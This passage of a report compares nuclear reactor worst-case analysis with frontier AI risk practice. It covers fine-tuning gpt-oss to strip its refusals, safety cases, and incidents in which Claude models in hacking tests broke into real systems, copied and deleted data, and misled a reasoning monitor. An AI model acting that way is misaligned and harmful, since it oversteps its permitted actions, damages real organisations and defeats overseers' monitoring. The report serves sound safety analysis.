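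The Three Mile Island accident was a small loss-of-coolant accident made worse by human error, and a single maintenance problem had disabled several backup pumps. Rasmussen's team had identified all three kinds of failure as important. They had also predicted that the containment could hold the radioactivity from severe core damage, and very little escaped. They had not found the exact sequence of failures. The pressurised-water reactor they had studied, at Surry in Virginia, came from a different manufacturer, and their trees did not include operators turning off the pumps after misreading a meter.

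The accident therefore supported the team's account of where reactors were weak. It could not confirm the figure of one in 17,000, since a single accident provides little evidence about a rate that low. But it gave the NRC a new reason to take the method seriously, and research soon began on the gaps the Lewis committee had found, including earthquakes, fires and human reliability.

### The paths nobody lists

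A risk assessment counts only the accidents that analysts put into it. Hanauer had raised this problem in the 1960s. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrated it on 22 March 1975, after the draft of WASH-1400 but before the final version. The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators could not monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely.

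An analyst who draws separate branches for pumps, valves and instruments will miss a fire like this one unless someone also checks where the cables for all three run. Once the fire had happened, Rasmussen's team could easily estimate the chance of core damage from a similar one, and they added that estimate to an appendix of the final report. Three years later, the Lewis committee still found the treatment of fires inadequate.

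The disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 is a less clear case. The plant's emergency power worked after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled it, and three reactor cores melted. Analysts had already thought of accidents like this. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all power as important, and a 1990 NRC study of five American plants considered earthquakes and floods. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee, said about 40 years after WASH-1400 that the report had missed no important accident sequence. But identifying this type of accident in general did not protect Fukushima Daiichi, because the people responsible for the plant expected a smaller tsunami.

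Fukushima also shows a difficulty with calculating risk one reactor at a time, because a single tsunami caused three reactors to melt down. If each reactor had a one-in-17,000 chance of melting down in a year, and the meltdowns were independent, the probability of all three happening in the same year would be about one in five trillion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn the general worry into a formula. An expert who calculates a tiny chance of disaster has really calculated the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

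P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

"Probing the Improbable" gives the example of a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. One in 1,000 is not a harsh estimate of the chance of a flaw. The paper cites an estimate, based on retractions of biomedical papers, that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do.

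The same sum can be applied to Rasmussen's worst case of one in 10 billion years. Suppose there was a one-in-1,000 chance that he had missed a path to it, and that accidents on that path would happen once in 100,000 years:

10⁻¹⁰ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁸

The total rises about a hundredfold, to one in 100 million years, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possible mistake. The assumed chance of a mistake also favours Rasmussen, because the 1974 draft showed that his 1973 figures had left out the most likely ways a core could melt.

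The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. If accidents on the missed path happened once in 10 million years, the total would only double. The formula cannot reliably replace Rasmussen's estimate, but it gives a good reason not to rely on his. The same allowance for a mistake has much less effect on larger probabilities. Adding it to the draft's core-melt figure of one in 17,000 would change that figure by less than 0.02 per cent.

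Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, nearly any correction will raise it, even though a flawed argument can also overstate the danger. They respond to the worry that every argument might be flawed by recommending a second, independent argument, because both are less likely to be wrong than either one alone. Independence is hard to achieve in risk assessments. A German study of the Biblis plant reached results similar to those of WASH-1400, but it used similar techniques and could have had the same omissions.

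A better defence of risk assessment is that engineers can use it to rank weaknesses without trusting the total. In the example with two pumps, operator error contributes more than pump failure, and an unlisted fire would not change that, so the owner would still do well to improve the instruments before buying another pump. Levine used WASH-1400 in this way, and found that some existing rules were too strict and others inadequate. In 1988 the NRC made a rule about the loss of all alternating-current power. The worst weakness may still be missing from the list, but even then engineers can use the ranking to find some useful repairs, which they might think unnecessary if they relied on a total that was too low.

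### Bounding accidents in the current rules

American regulators never stopped using design-basis accidents. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for wider use of risk assessment, but as a complement to deterministic design and a support for defence in depth. Designers of large water-cooled reactors still have to analyse chosen accidents, such as a major rupture of the cooling system.

In March 2026 the NRC finished a new set of rules, Part 53, which Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes as a framework for advanced reactors. The rules took effect on 29 April. Companies may choose them or keep to the older rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC's web page *Part 53* says the new rules give risk assessment a "prominent role" but also allow "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination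 of the two.

The industry hopes that a single bounding accident will count as one of these evaluations. In a slide presentation, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), a trade association, argued that a maximum hypothetical or maximum credible accident "should be acceptable". The NRC's guidance was still a draft, and the institute expected the agency's staff to find it easier to review an application centred on risk assessment.

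The NRC goes further in a proposal for very small reactors, known as Part 57 and published on 1 May as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). An applicant would have to show that nobody outside the site would receive more than 1 rem in a bounding accident, and could choose between two ways of doing so:

- For a **maximum hypothetical accident**, the applicant assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however improbable it may be, and needs no detailed risk assessment.
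- For a **maximum credible accident**, the applicant leaves out unrealistic assumptions and can use modern risk methods to decide which events are credible. This takes more work but may justify a smaller site.

In 1962 the AEC used the maximum credible accident because it could not calculate probabilities. Under Part 57, applicants willing to do more of that calculation would use it instead, and those who wanted to avoid the calculation would assume a worse accident. Assuming a worse accident is practical because a small core has much less to release than a large one. Both methods still use the "maximum allowable leak rates", so the result depends, as in TID-14844, on the remaining barriers leaking no faster than the rules permit.

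The NRC would add a limit of 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium in each reactor. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), a set of slides for the agency's advisory committee, describes the limit as a way to screen designs without analysing severe accidents. The agency's survey of reactor designs found 71 to 154 tonnes in large water-cooled reactors at the start of a fuel cycle and about 43 tonnes in a large molten salt reactor. No other design had more than 9.3 tonnes, just under the limit.

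A limit on the contents of the core also limits the release from any accident, because a reactor cannot release more than it holds. Neither trees nor chosen accidents offer this advantage. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, it is a second argument for safety that does not depend on a complete list of failures. But fuel mass is a rough measure of the danger. The amount of iodine-131 in a core and the heat just after shutdown depend mainly on the reactor's power, which the proposal does not limit. Devanney complains in the blog post *Part 57* that the NRC never defines "comparable" and that one could compare even a 1-gigawatt plant with a microreactor. The NRC has asked whether it should replace the mass limit with a performance test, such as how fast the fuel would heat up if no heat escaped.

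The executive order behind the proposal set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. In late October, the NRC had only just finished its first major change to reactor rules under that order, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). That change was a different measure, on the use of government test data.

Much else in the proposal depends on the applicant choosing the right bounding accident. The NRC does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these reactors. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* points out that the agency also would not define an emergency planning zone around them, because it expects any accident to have small consequences. If an applicant overlooked a worse accident, people living nearby would have fewer other protections than people near a large plant.

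## Bounding the worst case in AI, 2023–2026

No published work appears to apply the maximum credible accident to AI. Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology draw broader lessons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for AI disasters, calls nuclear energy the "most direct parallel" to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Critics of nuclear comparisons had objected that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are centrally controlled and have clear physical limits. The paper replies that it deals with civilian power stations, but power reactors also have clear physical limits, so that part of the objection stands. AI companies do not describe their safety work in terms of reactor accidents, and the parallels below between particular practices are this report's interpretation.

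### One worst case

The closest AI equivalent to a single bounding accident analysis is a study that OpenAI carried out in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that determine its output. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model and change the safeguards. It loses both abilities when it publishes the weights, and nobody can reverse a release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that users can remove safeguards much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Testing whether the released model refuses dangerous requests therefore gives little idea of what an attacker could do with it.

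In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group with a computing budget of millions of dollars, able to retrain gpt-oss but not to build an equally good model from scratch. Using OpenAI's best training methods, they removed the model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for serious danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

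The altered model refused almost nothing. Its biology scores rose substantially, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, by one point, and roughly matched o3 on a set of outside tests. Its hacking scores barely changed. In simulated computer networks, it failed every exercise unless the testers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model stayed below High, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

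The method has much in common with TID-14844. The researchers assumed that a safeguard had failed, made pessimistic assumptions about the attacker and compared the result with a reference value. But the AEC's engineers had good reason to think their calculated doses were too high, whereas Wallace and colleagues give reasons why their result may be too low. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

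OpenAI also judged gpt-oss partly by how much danger it added beyond that of models already available. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But it does not limit the total danger from successive releases. The AEC's reference dose of 25 rem stayed the same however many reactors utilities built, while each new open-weight model raises the baseline for judging the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High capability without a clear jump in any one of them.

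### Lists of scenarios

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to model a wider range of risks. OpenAI, which wrote its governance framework partly to meet the Code, develops risk scenarios for hacking, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each scenario describes how an AI system's abilities or behaviour could lead to a particular harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow each one. The University of Michigan's lawyers asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar list in 1961.

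A reactor has to withstand its design-basis accidents, whereas an AI company's threshold marks the point at which the company must consider more safeguards. Below that point, Google accepts the risk because the model should lack the abilities it would need to contribute much to severe harm. "Below the threshold" thus serves the same purpose as "not credible" did for the AEC, and it is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Google admits that its assessments involve some "subjective analysis". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI that can do AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

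That admission appears on the update page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the policy's first version, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Two weeks after the admission, Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced regular reports that "quantify risk" across all its released models. The AEC had turned to numbers in a similar position, when other agencies and the courts no longer accepted its judgement that the worst accidents were not credible.

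### Numbers and safety cases

The fullest argument for an AI counterpart to WASH-1400 comes from Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, in different proportions. The US Navy certifies submarine hulls only on evidence that inspectors can verify, which excludes probabilities, while banks rely mainly on probabilities and add fixed stress tests. Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to use both kinds of method, and favour event trees and fault trees. They describe a scheme in which developers would estimate likely deaths or economic damage and regulators would compare the estimates with limits set in advance.

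They also review a simple formula by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025):

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the three probabilities are 30, 1 and 10 per cent, which are invented numbers. Their product is 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be between one in 90,000 and one in 120. A regulator with a limit of one in 10,000 could not tell whether the system met it.

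Better inputs would narrow the range, but they are hard to get. Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves failed. Murray (2025), in work that Touzet and colleagues describe, showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. This is a reasonable way to turn test scores into probabilities, but the answers are opinions about attacks that may never have happened.

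On the deterministic side, Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They call a fixed list of design-basis accidents "unworkable" for AI, because a general-purpose system can do too many things and may have unexpected abilities, and because nobody can test a real loss of control. Instead, they want research on systems that developers could prove safe. That may be a good research goal, but the nuclear industry never met such a standard. The AEC's own task force conceded in 1967 that it could not prove severe accidents impossible. Nuclear history gives more support to combining the two methods than to demanding a probability of zero.

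Anthropic and Google have also adopted safety cases, which Britain formally introduced in nuclear regulation in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one based on inability, in which the developer argues that the system is acceptable because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and supports this claim with tests showing that the model falls short of certain dangerous abilities.

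Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. In other industries, engineers develop the argument from the start of design until the system goes out of use. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not because test aircraft failed to crash. A safety case begun after development risks becoming "paper safety", a document that approves what the company has already built. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the AI literature, including the work by Buhl and colleagues, briefly discusses earlier stages. The AEC's method did well in this respect, because a utility that calculated too high a dose could strengthen the containment or choose another site before it built anything. A company that tests a finished model has fewer options.

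### What limits the harm

TID-14844 began with a limit that engineers could calculate, the amount of fission products in the core. An AI model has no comparable figure. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but this threshold doesn't limit how large the harm could be.

Most existing limits on the harm a model can do come from outside the model. OpenAI notes that someone building a nuclear weapon would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. A model on an isolated computer can do harm only through the people who use it. Each limit applies to one kind of harm or one setting, and it can disappear when somebody gives the model a new tool.

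Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the closest equivalent to the NRC's proposed limit on microreactor fuel. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because users cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. But users can supply the missing information themselves, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which ability. OpenAI took a milder approach with gpt-oss, cutting several sets of biology data by about half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. Nobody can yet measure what a model could help someone do in the way the NRC can weigh a reactor's fuel.

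This is a serious difference, but the physical limit on a reactor was less useful than it looks, because the AEC's siting rule also depended on an intact containment. An AI developer could likewise estimate the most harm a particular model could do in a particular setting with stated safeguards working. The AEC's engineers could also calculate how much worse the accident would be if the containment failed, but AI developers cannot yet make the equivalent calculation for their safeguards.

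### What makes a scenario credible

The AEC's choice of a broken pipe drew at least partly on the physics of steam, steel and decay heat. AI developers have less to draw on because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, they fit billions or trillions of numbers to data rather than assemble parts they have designed, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how a model might fail. Instead, they rely on experts' ideas about attackers and on tests of the model's behaviour. Those tests are becoming less reliable because, as Tse and colleagues report, the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

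The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Applying the rule requires at least a rough probability, which the word "credible" does not give. It also requires a scale of harm that extends to catastrophes. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) describes how industrial risk assessors sort injuries into a few classes, for instance from first aid to fatality, and such a scale puts one death and a million deaths in the same class.

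One response is to require evidence before dismissing a scenario. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Kenneth Downes followed a similar principle in his update of WASH-740, and the AEC found the results too alarming to publish. The principle is less awkward for an AI company, which can respond by adding safeguards. But as tests rule out less, more models count as dangerous, and the threshold becomes less useful for deciding which ones need the most attention.

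### When the barriers are missing

In July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The tests used fictional targets, and the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives these accounts:

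| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
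| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

Network isolation, the equivalent of a reactor's containment, was absent from the start. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards against hacking that it builds into its public models, as is normal in such tests. The only remaining safeguard was the models' own judgement. Anthropic found that they tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. The research model stopped its attack, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from various points.

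Anthropic also found a weakness resembling the common-cause failures that worried Epler. It tested a new monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The model and the monitor would both have made the same mistake, and more monitors of that kind might have made it too. The filters on one of Anthropic's public models were a more independent defence, and would have blocked the three incidents that the company studied closely.

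The incidents also show that an average failure rate may reveal little. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent.

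In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access instead of isolating it, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The nuclear comparison is still useful. Once reactor engineers recognised the possibility of the China syndrome, they could no longer treat their barriers as independent. AI developers have no better reason to assume that isolation, monitoring and a model's judgement will fail independently.

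### Designing against an attacker

Unlike a burst pipe, an attacker can search for the weakest part of a plant. Suppose a system has ten possible ways in, each independently secure 99 per cent of the time. A fault that affects one at random has a 1 per cent chance of hitting an open one. An attacker who can try all ten has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent, of finding at least one open.

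The nuclear industry deals with sabotage through a "design-basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. NRC regulations cover the attackers' training, weapons and vehicles, and possible help from an employee. The agency keeps the details secret and tests the guards with mock attacks. The threat is limited to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to resist, and the government is responsible for defending against anything larger. The NRC made the requirements stricter after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

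OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a fixed budget and fixed skills, is effectively a design-basis threat. The idea works less well for open-weight models, because one group's success can give everyone else access in a way that a break-in at one power station does not. Tse and colleagues point out that a well-resourced group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They therefore recommend assessing the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, which means planning for the strongest likely attacker even if most users lack that skill.

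A model might also act on aims of its own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents, but Touzet and colleagues warn that AI models can find ways around safety rules, so even a well-defined limit may not hold. The closest nuclear parallel is the disloyal employee. Deterministic analysis has an advantage over probabilities here because nobody knows how to estimate the chance that a model will turn against its developer, but an analyst can assume that it does and work out what its access would let it do. The inability argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* already takes this approach.

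### The case for bounding

Bounding analysis was attractive in 1962 mainly because it needed no failure rates, and this is still a good reason to use it. AI companies gather experience much faster than utilities do. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. But a long record helps little if it omits the circumstances that matter, and Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. The record also goes out of date whenever a company replaces the model.

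A bounding analysis might have revealed the weakness without predicting the misconfiguration or the models' mistaken reasoning. Suppose that before the tests an analyst had assumed that the network was open, that the safeguards were off, as they always were in these tests, and that the model would attack anything it could reach. The analyst would have concluded that the model could attack real organisations and that only the network isolation prevented it. That would have been a strong reason to check the isolation separately before each test or to add another barrier. Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards.

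Outsiders can also challenge a bounding analysis without redoing it. Oak Ridge and the Michigan lawyers could criticise the AEC's draft rule in 1961 because the agency had written down its assumptions. OpenAI published the budget and skills of its hypothetical attacker, so a reader who thinks a hostile government would spend more can ask for a harder test. An expert's estimate that the chance of misuse is 1 per cent is harder to challenge, unless the expert also explains how they reached it.
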